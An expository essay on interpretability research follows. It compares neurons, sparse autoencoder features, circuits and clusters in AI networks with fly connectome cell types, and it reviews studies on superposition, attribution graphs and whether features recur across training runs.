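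Suppose a layer has four neurons but needs to represent six properties of a text, A to F. It can do so by using a different pair of neurons for each property:

| Property present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 is active for A, B and C, so telling which of them is present requires the pattern across all four neurons. This code fails when properties occur together, because A and F together activate all four neurons, and so do B and E. Superposition therefore works best for properties that rarely occur together.

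Larger layers have room for far more features. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) use a theorem about nearly perpendicular directions to argue that the number of features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its number of neurons, n. Their formula is e^(ε²n/8), where ε is the distortion allowed. With 10,000 neurons and 10% distortion, it gives about 270,000 directions.

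### Recovering features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a larger network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In its basic form, it has two steps:

f = ReLU(W_enc × (x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec × f + b

Here x is the list of activations and f is the list of feature values, which is usually several times longer. The first step, the encoder, calculates how strongly each feature is present. The second, the decoder, multiplies each feature's value by its direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the results to give x̂, an approximation of x. The terms b and b_enc are constants that the autoencoder learns.

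For the four neurons above, an encoder could detect A by adding the activations of neurons 1 and 2 and subtracting 1. When A is present, this gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. When B is present, it gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and when F is present, it gives −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Five similar detectors detect the other properties. The decoder's direction for A is (1, 1, 0, 0), which reproduces the original activations exactly.

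Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimize a loss with two parts:

loss = (sum of squared differences between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the feature values)

The first part rewards accuracy, the second penalizes having many active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Training usually fixes the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise it could reduce the penalty by shrinking the feature values and lengthening the directions to compensate.

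The penalty explains why training might find A instead of the individual neurons. A dictionary with one feature for each neuron would also reproduce (1, 1, 0, 0) exactly, but it would need two features with a value of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A alone needs a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The penalty also makes feature values too small. For A, the loss is lowest when the value is λ/2 below √2, so some error remains.

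Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, so training an autoencoder doesn't reveal how many features there are. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several narrower ones, much as a taxonomist can split a cell type. In a related problem, called absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a narrower feature covers them. For example, a feature for words beginning with L might be inactive for "lion" if another feature represents lions.

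### Linking features into a circuit

To explain a network's answer, researchers also need to know how features affect one another. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) studies these effects with a "replacement model", in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLPs. A transcoder uses features to predict an MLP's output from its input, whereas an autoencoder reproduces activations at one place in the network. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can contribute to the outputs of several later layers.

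The method produces an attribution graph of how the model processes one prompt. The nodes, as listed on PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, are the active features, the input tokens, the possible outputs and error nodes, which hold whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. An edge measures the direct effect of one node on another. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the method, the interactions between features are linear because the method holds the attention patterns fixed. So a feature with a value of 2 and a connection of strength 0.3 to another feature contributes 0.6 to it.

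Unlike the edges in a connectome, which are part of the animal's wiring, the edges in an attribution graph describe how a model processes one prompt. Inactive features contribute nothing, so another prompt can give a different graph for the same model. To test a graph, researchers change the values of some features and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Anthropic researchers used features to study how a model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found groups of features for intermediate steps, including one for Texas. Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports a companion paper's finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

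These graphs directly explain the replacement model, and they explain the original model only as far as the two agree. According to notes from Knowledge Atlas, the replacement model with the largest transcoder chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Error nodes help make up the difference on a given prompt, but they have no interpretation. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that attribution graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps a model took.

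### Clusters in the weight graph

Before sparse autoencoders became popular, several researchers tried to divide AI networks into modules, much as others have divided connectomes. This work is now mainly of historical interest because it dealt with image classifiers, not language models. But it included controls that are useful for judging any clustering.

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, turned each network into a graph whose edges were the sizes of the weights, ignoring their signs and directions. They divided the graph with spectral clustering and scored the result with the normalized cut:

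n-cut = sum over clusters of (weight of edges leaving the cluster) / (total weight of edges attached to its neurons)

A lower n-cut is better. In the fly example of two parallel chains, grouping by chain gives an n-cut of 0, because no edge leaves either chain. Grouping by type gives 3, because no edge stays within any of the three groups. Like modularity, n-cut favours groups with dense internal connections.

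To test whether the clusters arose simply from having some large weights, the team shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled networks. In one experiment, they trained networks to recognize handwritten digits with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, and removed 90% of the weights. All 10 trained networks had lower n-cuts than all 320 shuffled versions. With ten clusters, the average n-cut was 6.7, compared with 7.4 after shuffling.

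Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives roughly the share of connection weight that crosses cluster boundaries. That share was 67% in the trained networks and 74% in the shuffled ones, so the clustering was statistically clear, but the clusters were still heavily connected to each other. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, also had lower n-cuts than at least 99 of 100 shuffled versions, but several smaller types of network did not reliably have lower n-cuts than their shuffled versions.

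Filan and colleagues found that networks were more clusterable, relative to shuffled ones, when the task required classifying two different images and adding the results. This fits the idea that clusters handle separate parts of a task, but the clusterability score can't confirm it, and the researchers didn't measure what individual clusters did.

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested function more directly. They divided each cluster by layer and compared each part with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. First, they removed each group and measured how much accuracy fell, and whether it fell more for some image classes than others. Then they generated an image to activate the whole group as strongly as possible, reasoning that neurons with related functions should respond to the same image.

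The table shows results for clusters based on weights across the whole network. A score of 1 means clusters and random groups did equally well on average. The maximum score is 2.

| Network and images | Loss of accuracy | Difference between classes | Response to one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, digits | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
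| VGG, small photographs | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.96 | Not reported |

In three of the five networks, removing a typical cluster did less damage than removing random neurons. Hod and colleagues still count the results as evidence of specialization, because an unusually large number of clusters did more damage when removed than nearly all their random counterparts. In the VGG trained on small photographs, clusters based on correlated activity also responded to a single image much better than random groups, with a score of 1.33. In all five networks, the average cluster specialized less in particular classes than random groups, although that VGG had an unusually large number of clusters that specialized more.

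The clusters in these networks were therefore useful for finding groups worth studying, which is how Hod and colleagues recommend using them. Their tests couldn't identify what any cluster does.

### Imposing modules, and clustering features

If ordinary training doesn't produce separate modules, researchers can change the training. The method in *Seeing is Believing* gives every neuron a position and penalizes long connections, which encourages connected neurons to form modules. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends this approach to networks trained with reinforcement learning and adds methods for finding the modules and describing what they do.

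Golechha and colleagues assigned neurons to clusters arbitrarily before training instead of searching for modules. They defined clusterability as the share of squared weights that lie inside clusters, and trained networks both to do the task and to increase clusterability. When they used spectral clustering to divide an ordinary image classifier in two, clusterability was only 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division.

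In a network trained for modularity with four clusters, individual clusters specialized in particular classes of image. One cluster could recognize deer on its own, and the network could no longer recognize deer once that cluster was removed. The smallest circuits that could recognize each class, found by removing unnecessary connections, were on average 61% larger in a network trained without the clusters.

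The researchers created the boundaries, so this result shows that a network can work in modules, but not that networks normally do. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to have four clusters in its MLPs. Most of its predictions then needed only one or two clusters, while a large fraction needed three or four in a model fine-tuned without the clustering.

Another option is to find features first and then cluster them. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) tried this with a modularity algorithm on small networks whose calculations used several frequencies. Features for different frequencies should interact little, so they should fall into different modules. In one hand-picked example they mostly did, after the researchers adjusted the setting that controls module size, but the results for other networks were less clear. The paper concludes that the algorithm didn't reliably separate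 the features by frequency.

### Are single neurons good enough?

The argument from superposition led many researchers to give up on neurons as units. Arora, Wu and colleagues, from Stanford and the AI research laboratory Transluce, think this was premature. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), they compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model.

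Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should score "are" above "is". The team ranked the units by their estimated effect on the difference between these scores. They kept the top units as the circuit and set all the others to their average activation. They then calculated:

faithfulness = (difference with only the circuit − difference with nothing) / (difference with the whole model − difference with nothing)

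"With nothing" means every unit is at its average. If the difference is 4 in the whole model, 3.6 with only the circuit and 0 with nothing, faithfulness is 0.9. The team also reversed the test by setting the circuit's units to their averages and keeping everything else. If the circuit includes everything that matters, the difference should then fall to about its value with nothing.

About 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, and circuits of autoencoder features were no smaller. Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier work had found neurons much worse. First, that work examined the MLP's output, in which each number mixes contributions from many neurons. Using the neurons themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, a different way of estimating each unit's effect removed the remaining difference.

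The team then repeated the Dallas experiment with neurons. For that prompt, they found 257 neurons with large effects and picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful. These formed six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", which matched the categories Anthropic's researchers had found with features. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing a group's activity altered the model's top answer for every group except "state". For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

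These results are good evidence that features aren't necessary for finding small circuits, but they don't show that individual neurons have single meanings. In the four-neuron example, suppose a task depends only on whether property A is present. The circuit needs just neurons 1 and 2, but each also responds to two other properties. A circuit for one task can therefore have few neurons even if superposition is common.

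Researchers who favour features could also point out that a person chose the 23 neurons from 257, and that several neurons in a group had similar roles, which a single feature might represent. Subject-verb agreement is a simple task, and a different dictionary might give smaller circuits. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that large neuron circuits are still too complicated for a person to interpret easily, and call for better ways to cluster the neurons.

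The six groups resemble cell types more than modules, since the team grouped neurons by what they seemed to represent and not by how densely they connected. Neurons and features led to the same intermediate steps in two different models, which also supports both methods. Arora and colleagues make the stronger criticism that researchers rarely check whether a dictionary improves on neurons. The autoencoder leaves an unexplained error and takes extra training, so it should have to outperform neurons to be worth using.

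### Networks with few connections

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, tried to avoid superposition by training transformers in which most weights are 0. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to 0. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained, which is similar to the sparsity of FlyWire. With so few connections, a model can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

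The team trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code. Setting everything outside a circuit to its average activity preserved performance on the task, but removing the circuit severely reduced performance.

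One circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A node can be a neuron or a channel that carries information between blocks. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

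A second circuit counts how deeply lists are nested. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, so the team predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause errors. The model did fail on longer lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence for the circuit than a plausible description of its neurons, because the team hadn't used these errors to find it.

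In these models, the individual neuron is often a good unit, but only some neurons had a single meaning across all the training data. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) argues that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can also be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

It is less clear how much this reveals about the AI systems people use. Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues say they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The team also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. To study an existing dense model, they trained a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. They describe the results of this approach as preliminary.

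### Dividing the weights themselves

Another option is to keep the original network and divide its weights into parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a method for this and tested it on small models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied an improved version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

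The method writes each weight matrix, W, as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ sum over subcomponents of U × Vᵀ

V is the direction a subcomponent reads from the activations, and U is the direction it writes to. If the activations have no component along V, the subcomponent does nothing. In the four-neuron example, let V be (1, 1, −1, −1). Multiplying each activation by the matching number and adding the results gives 2 for property A, −2 for F and 0 for the other four, so a subcomponent with this V has an effect only when A or F is present. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that share neurons.

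Many sets of subcomponents add up to the same matrix. To choose among them, the researchers train a second network to predict, for each input, how far each subcomponent can be removed without changing the model's output. The training favours subcomponents that are needed as rarely as possible. It also tests the predictions by removing supposedly unnecessary subcomponents in different combinations. The 2025 method chose these combinations at random, while the 2026 version searches for ones that disrupt the output.

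Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this solves a problem with transcoders, which replace part of the network with a different kind of function. A feature circuit may describe the model's behaviour accurately without showing which weights produce it, so it is hard to know how to edit them. Using subcomponents, the team changed how the model predicts emoticons. They also report that their method needs fewer active parts than transcoders for the same accuracy under standard training. It also splits features less often, they report, and its parts are about as easy to interpret.

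The method's developers made these comparisons themselves. Their 67-million-parameter model is also less than 1% the size of the Llama model that Arora and colleagues studied. The developers also created a way to cluster subcomponents into larger components, but rarely used it because most subcomponents were already interpretable on their own.

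## Do AI units meet the tests applied to fly cell types?

The hardest test of the hemibrain's cell types was whether researchers could find them in a second brain. For an AI network, the closest equivalent to a second brain is a second training run. Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, so training again with a new seed gives a network with the same architecture and training data but different weights.

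Researchers can also test features by retraining only the sparse autoencoder on the same network. This is more like having a second team classify the same brain, as when two teams sorted FlyWire's right optic lobe into 227 and 156 types. A feature that disappears when only the autoencoder's seed changes may be more a product of the analysis than of the network. But a feature may be a real part of one network even if it disappears when the network is retrained from a different seed.

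### Neurons in retrained networks

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 networks that differed only in their seeds. They scored each neuron in one network as follows:

1. In each of the other four networks, find the neuron whose activations correlate most strongly with this one's over 100 million tokens.
2. Average the four correlations.
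3. Repeat both steps after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of the other networks. This keeps the layer's information but destroys its individual neurons.
4. Subtract the second average from the first.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its average correlation exceeded that of the mixed networks by more than 0.5. A neuron with an average correlation of 0.85 would pass if the mixed networks gave 0.25. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed (about 1.3%), compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues admit that no principle determines the threshold, but a neuron that matched well in one network usually matched well in all four.

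In flies, by contrast, Schlegel and colleagues expect 99% of hemibrain neurons to have a close look-alike in FlyWire. The fly figure is based on shape and the GPT-2 figure on activity, and Kenyon cells that look alike in two flies may respond to different odours. Even so, the gap is very large. Gurnee and colleagues take their GPT-2 result as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for most of what a network does.

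That conclusion may be too strong. Arora and colleagues found small circuits of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B without asking whether those neurons exist in any other network. A neuron with no counterpart elsewhere can still help explain its own network, although the explanation may not apply to others.

### Features from a second autoencoder

Researchers usually compare two autoencoders by measuring the cosine similarity between their features' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most of the studies below require a similarity of at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. That is far closer than chance would produce in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

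Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a strict version of this rule. They paired the features of two autoencoders one-to-one, once by their encoder directions and once by their decoder directions. A feature counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The share was 42% for the language model Pythia 160M and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary four times as large.

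Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) later trained 96 autoencoders on a single layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*). About 52% of features were stable, meaning they had a match in at least 95% of the other runs. Another 10% were unstable, with a match in 5% of runs or fewer, and the remaining 38% fell in between.

These were TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest feature values for each token and set the rest to 0. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 64% of features recurred in all three of their runs at k = 64, but only 3% did at k = 256. At k = 256, most features hardly ever fired, but even among the rest, only about 16% recurred.

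*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports the lowest figures, which come from several language models, some with part of their weights removed.

| Study | Network | Criterion | Features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | Same partner by encoder and decoder, similarity of at least 0.7 in both | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Same | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Decoder similarity of at least 0.7 in 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
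| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M | Decoder similarity of at least 0.7 in both other runs | 64% (k = 64), 56% (k = 128), 3% (k = 256) |
| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | Several, including pruned versions | Each is the other's closest match, similarity of at least 0.7 | 1.1% to 3.9% |

The matching rule probably doesn't explain the bottom row. Gerasimov and colleagues found that requiring one-to-one matches barely changed their set of matched features, and Paulo and Belrose's rule looks at least as strict. Differences in training are a more likely cause. Among the features that Lim and colleagues could label as stable or unstable, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million training tokens to 76% after a billion. Even after 10 billion tokens, though, about 8% of features were still unstable in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting.

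Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should routinely check whether features recur, and report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on a language model. This is the average similarity after the best one-to-one matching, so it can't be compared with the percentages above. The score would be 0.80 if every feature had a similarity of 0.8, and all of them passed the 0.7 threshold, but also if half had a similarity of 1 and half 0.6, and only half passed.

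Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency. If each activation is a sum of a few features, and the autoencoder reproduces it perfectly with the same number of features, then under certain conditions only one dictionary is possible. In a test with 16 artificial features, TopK autoencoders recovered the true ones with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for basic autoencoders. But the test used the true number of features and the true number active at once, and nobody knows these numbers for a language model. On real activations, Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues both found that basic autoencoders did better than TopK ones. In one setting, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of the basic autoencoder's features were stable, though it reproduced the activations less accurately than the TopK version.

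### What happens to the features that don't recur?

When hemibrain types did not recur in the second brain, their neurons were usually present there but grouped differently. Something similar seems to happen with autoencoder features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features lie mostly in a lower-dimensional part of the activation space, which is nearly the same in every run. Autoencoders with different seeds learn different directions within it, much as two maps of the same area can use different axes.

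They reproduced this effect with artificial data. Of 100 features, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane had about a 25% chance of reappearing. Crowding many features into few dimensions is therefore enough to cause instability, though it may not be the only cause in a real network.

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls this kind of result "weak universality", because the arrangement of features is similar even though the features differ. Kenyon cells in the fly are a reasonable comparison, since the population recurs from fly to fly but its individual cells do not. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that for some parts of a network the recurring unit may be a whole set of directions.

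Unstable features also affect the model's predictions less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable and unstable features, taking four times as many unstable ones because those fire less often. Removing the stable features still damaged the predictions much more. Unstable features tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

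A feature with a plausible description may not recur in another training run. Paulo and Belrose found interpretable features that appeared in only one of their nine runs, so the dictionary from a single run is likely to miss some. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automated descriptions of the resulting features could still score well, but few of the features recurred across runs.

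Fly researchers who had data from only one hemisphere struggled to tell a conserved difference from an accident. A single autoencoder run is more informative. Lim and colleagues used six statistics from one run to predict which features would recur in others. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature lay to its neighbours. Contrary to their expectations, crowded features recurred more often than isolated ones. The comparable rule in flies is that edges with more than ten synapses usually recur.

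Gerasimov and colleagues also collected features from many runs, kept the ones most likely to recur and built new dictionaries from them. After brief further training, the new dictionaries reproduced the activations nearly as well as ordinary ones. Schlegel and colleagues' revised definition of a cell type similarly relies on recurrence.

### Features when the network itself changes

The recurrence rates for features come from a second analysis of the same network, which is a weaker test than finding fly cell types again in a different brain. The rates look similar to the 56% of shape-based hemibrain types that Schlegel and colleagues found in FlyWire without ambiguity, but a fair comparison would require finding features separately in two networks trained from different seeds, then matching them by the tokens they respond to.

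There is less evidence on retrained networks. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve physics equations. Autoencoders with different seeds found different features in the same network, with an average similarity of about 0.35. But when the networks themselves were retrained, the features' causal effects stayed about as localised, by one measure, so a general property of the features can recur even if the individual features don't.

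*Features of SAEs are universal*, a post by an independent researcher, compares nine Pythia networks trained from different seeds. In most layers, an autoencoder trained on one network reconstructed another network's activations less accurately than guessing their average would. After the researcher rotated the second network's activations to line up with the first's, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of their variance. The researcher proposes that each training run learns the same features but orients them differently.

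Two details weaken this claim. Random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations scored 94% to 98%, so a high score doesn't show that individual features recur. The post also reports that feature directions match closely across networks without rotation, with an average similarity above 0.9. If the networks differed by a random rotation, the closest match for a typical feature would have a similarity of only around 0.2. Shared starting values for the autoencoders might explain the close matches, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that shared starting values inflated the matches in an earlier study of a different model.

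The studies so far establish even less about clusters. Filan and colleagues' digit-recognition networks were all clusterable, but that doesn't show they contained the same clusters.

### Is there a right size for the dictionary?

Features that recur in every run may still depend on how many features the researchers asked for. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines canonical units as unique, complete and atomic, meaning that there is only one correct set, it leaves nothing out, and no unit in it divides into smaller ones. The researchers tested whether any size of dictionary meets this standard.

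One test of completeness adds features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improves, the added feature carries information that the smaller dictionary missed, and if it gets worse, the feature duplicates something already there. In a comparison of GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 features, 657 features in the larger one had no close match in the smaller, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding these unmatched features usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

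Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem, because they can merge separate properties into one feature. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe a blue square with "blue" and "square", while a dictionary of nine can have one feature for each combination. Training for sparsity favours the larger dictionary because it needs only one active feature per object instead of two, even though "blue square" isn't a basic property.

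To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It described 49,152 features using 2,304 simpler ones, about four per feature. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, against 20% expected by chance.

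This is good evidence that many features have related parts, but weaker evidence that the features aren't real units. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so much of what distinguishes the Einstein feature may lie outside those parts. Something that can be described by its parts can also still work as one unit. An analyst can describe a DA1 lPN by its transmitter, lineage and route, and still treat it as one type. A better test would be whether the network uses the Einstein feature in ways its parts can't account for.

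Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. Fly researchers face a similar choice between lumping and splitting, but under the multi-brain definition they stop splitting at the smallest groups that recur in every hemisphere. Under a similar rule for features, researchers would stop enlarging the dictionary once the new features no longer recurred across runs. Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that such a limit might exist, because the share of features common to two runs fell as dictionaries grew. However, the rule wouldn't guarantee atomic features, because a composite feature such as "blue square" would also recur if sparsity favoured it in every run.

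### Compression, prediction and intervention

Cell types shorten the list of units needed to describe a whole brain, but autoencoders lengthen the list for a network, as when Lim and colleagues used 8,192 features to describe 512 activations. The description of a single token does become shorter, because at most 64 features are active at k = 64. Features have no clear advantage over neurons for explaining one task, since Arora and colleagues found equally small circuits with both. Clusters give the shortest list, but those in Filan and colleagues' networks were so heavily connected to each other that it is hard to describe one without the rest.

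Prediction is a different kind of test in an AI network, because researchers can calculate every activation exactly. A unit is useful here if it helps a person predict what the network will do in an untried case. The best example among the studies above comes from Gao and colleagues, who used a circuit of neurons to correctly predict their model's errors on long lists, though that model was unusually sparse. The agreement between Anthropic's replacement model and the original is weaker evidence for features, because it measures the replacement's accuracy more than how well people can predict from its features.

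Neurons and features both have evidence from interventions. Gurnee and colleagues fixed one GPT-2 "entropy neuron" at a series of values and did the same to 20 random neurons for comparison. As they had predicted from the entropy neuron's weights, raising its value made the model less certain about the next token but hardly changed which tokens it ranked highest. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) finds that removing universal neurons makes the model's predictions significantly worse. For features, the experiments with "Texas" and other intermediate steps gave specific effects, which Arora and colleagues reproduced with neurons.

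Hod and colleagues' removal experiments showed that clusters do poorly on this test. Clusters do better when researchers build them in during training, as Golechha and colleagues did.

### What corresponds to a cell type?

The closest match to a fly cell type may be a channel in a convolutional network, a kind of network often used for images. A channel is a grid of neurons that share one set of weights, so each neuron detects the same pattern at a different position in the image. If a layer has 50 by 50 positions, each channel has 2,500 neurons but only one set of weights to interpret.

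In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah lists this weight sharing as an advantage of studying artificial networks over brains. But the fly's optic lobe offers a similar advantage, because types such as L1 repeat in every column with much the same partners. In Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model, each type is in effect a channel, with the same parameters and wiring repeated across the eye. The comparison between channels and types is an inference from how the two are built, and it is inexact because neurons in a channel have identical weights, while real L1 cells vary.

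The comparison also works only for types that repeat across space. Most of the types that Schlegel and colleagues matched between FlyWire and the hemibrain have just one neuron in each hemisphere. These types mainly serve to identify corresponding neurons in different flies. Their nearest AI counterpart is a universal neuron, which has a match in every retrained network. Fly types therefore group copies within one brain and match neurons between brains, and no single AI unit clearly does both.

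Researchers have also sorted channels into larger groups. *Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Olah and colleagues, proposes that features are the fundamental unit of a network, that weights link them into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. In another article that year, they explored the first five layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, they found detectors for colour, curves and simple shapes, and some that resemble the "complex cells" neuroscientists found in animals' visual systems.

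Such detectors form neuron families, whose members have related functions. Curve detectors, for example, respond to curves at different orientations. A family resembles the fly's T4 neurons, whose four subtypes detect motion in different directions, so a single channel is more like a subtype such as T4c. But researchers group neurons into families mainly by their responses, while most fly types are defined by shape and wiring. Families are thus closer to the motion and colour systems that Matsliah and colleagues proposed for the optic lobe.

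Some of these detectors reappear in other vision networks. Gurnee and colleagues cite curve detectors as an example, but note that findings are mixed on whether retrained networks learn the same representations.

### Why language models are harder

A language model also reuses its weights, because each MLP neuron applies the same weights to every token in the text. Researchers already count a neuron's copies at different tokens as one neuron, which gives the medium-sized GPT-2 98,304 MLP neurons. These neurons don't share weights with each other, so weight sharing can't show which of them belong together.

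Gurnee and colleagues instead grouped universal neurons by what they respond to. Some families respond to a particular word, to the previous token or to a position in the text, and others to grammar or subject matter. One family responds to single letters and to tokens that begin with them, and 18 of the 26 letters have at least one such neuron.

Several neurons in one network often respond to the same word, much as a fly type can have several cells. In one case, 105 neurons responded to the start of the text. But few of these apparent duplicates had nearly identical weights. They may all respond to one common feature but differ in their responses to rarer features, or the network may combine their separate, imperfect estimates. Either way, merging them into one node could discard information that the network uses.

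Gurnee and colleagues also compare neurons that mainly affect the output to motor neurons. They identified these artificial neurons by their effects on later parts of the network, which is closer to how fly researchers use a neuron's output partners. But they sorted only universal neurons into the families based on responses, so those families cover a small fraction of the network.

### Where the comparison breaks down

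Flies share a developmental programme that produces particular neurons from particular stem cells, so researchers can use a neuron's lineage as evidence of its type. Retrained networks share only their architecture, data and training method, so there is less reason to expect each neuron in one network to have a counterpart in another. A low recurrence rate may therefore result from how training works rather than from a poor choice of unit.

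AI researchers can also repeat and alter their experiments far more freely than fly researchers can. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders and then repeated the analysis on an untrained network. Fly researchers have only a few connectomes, each of which took years of proofreading, and they have no fly with a randomly wired brain to use as a control.
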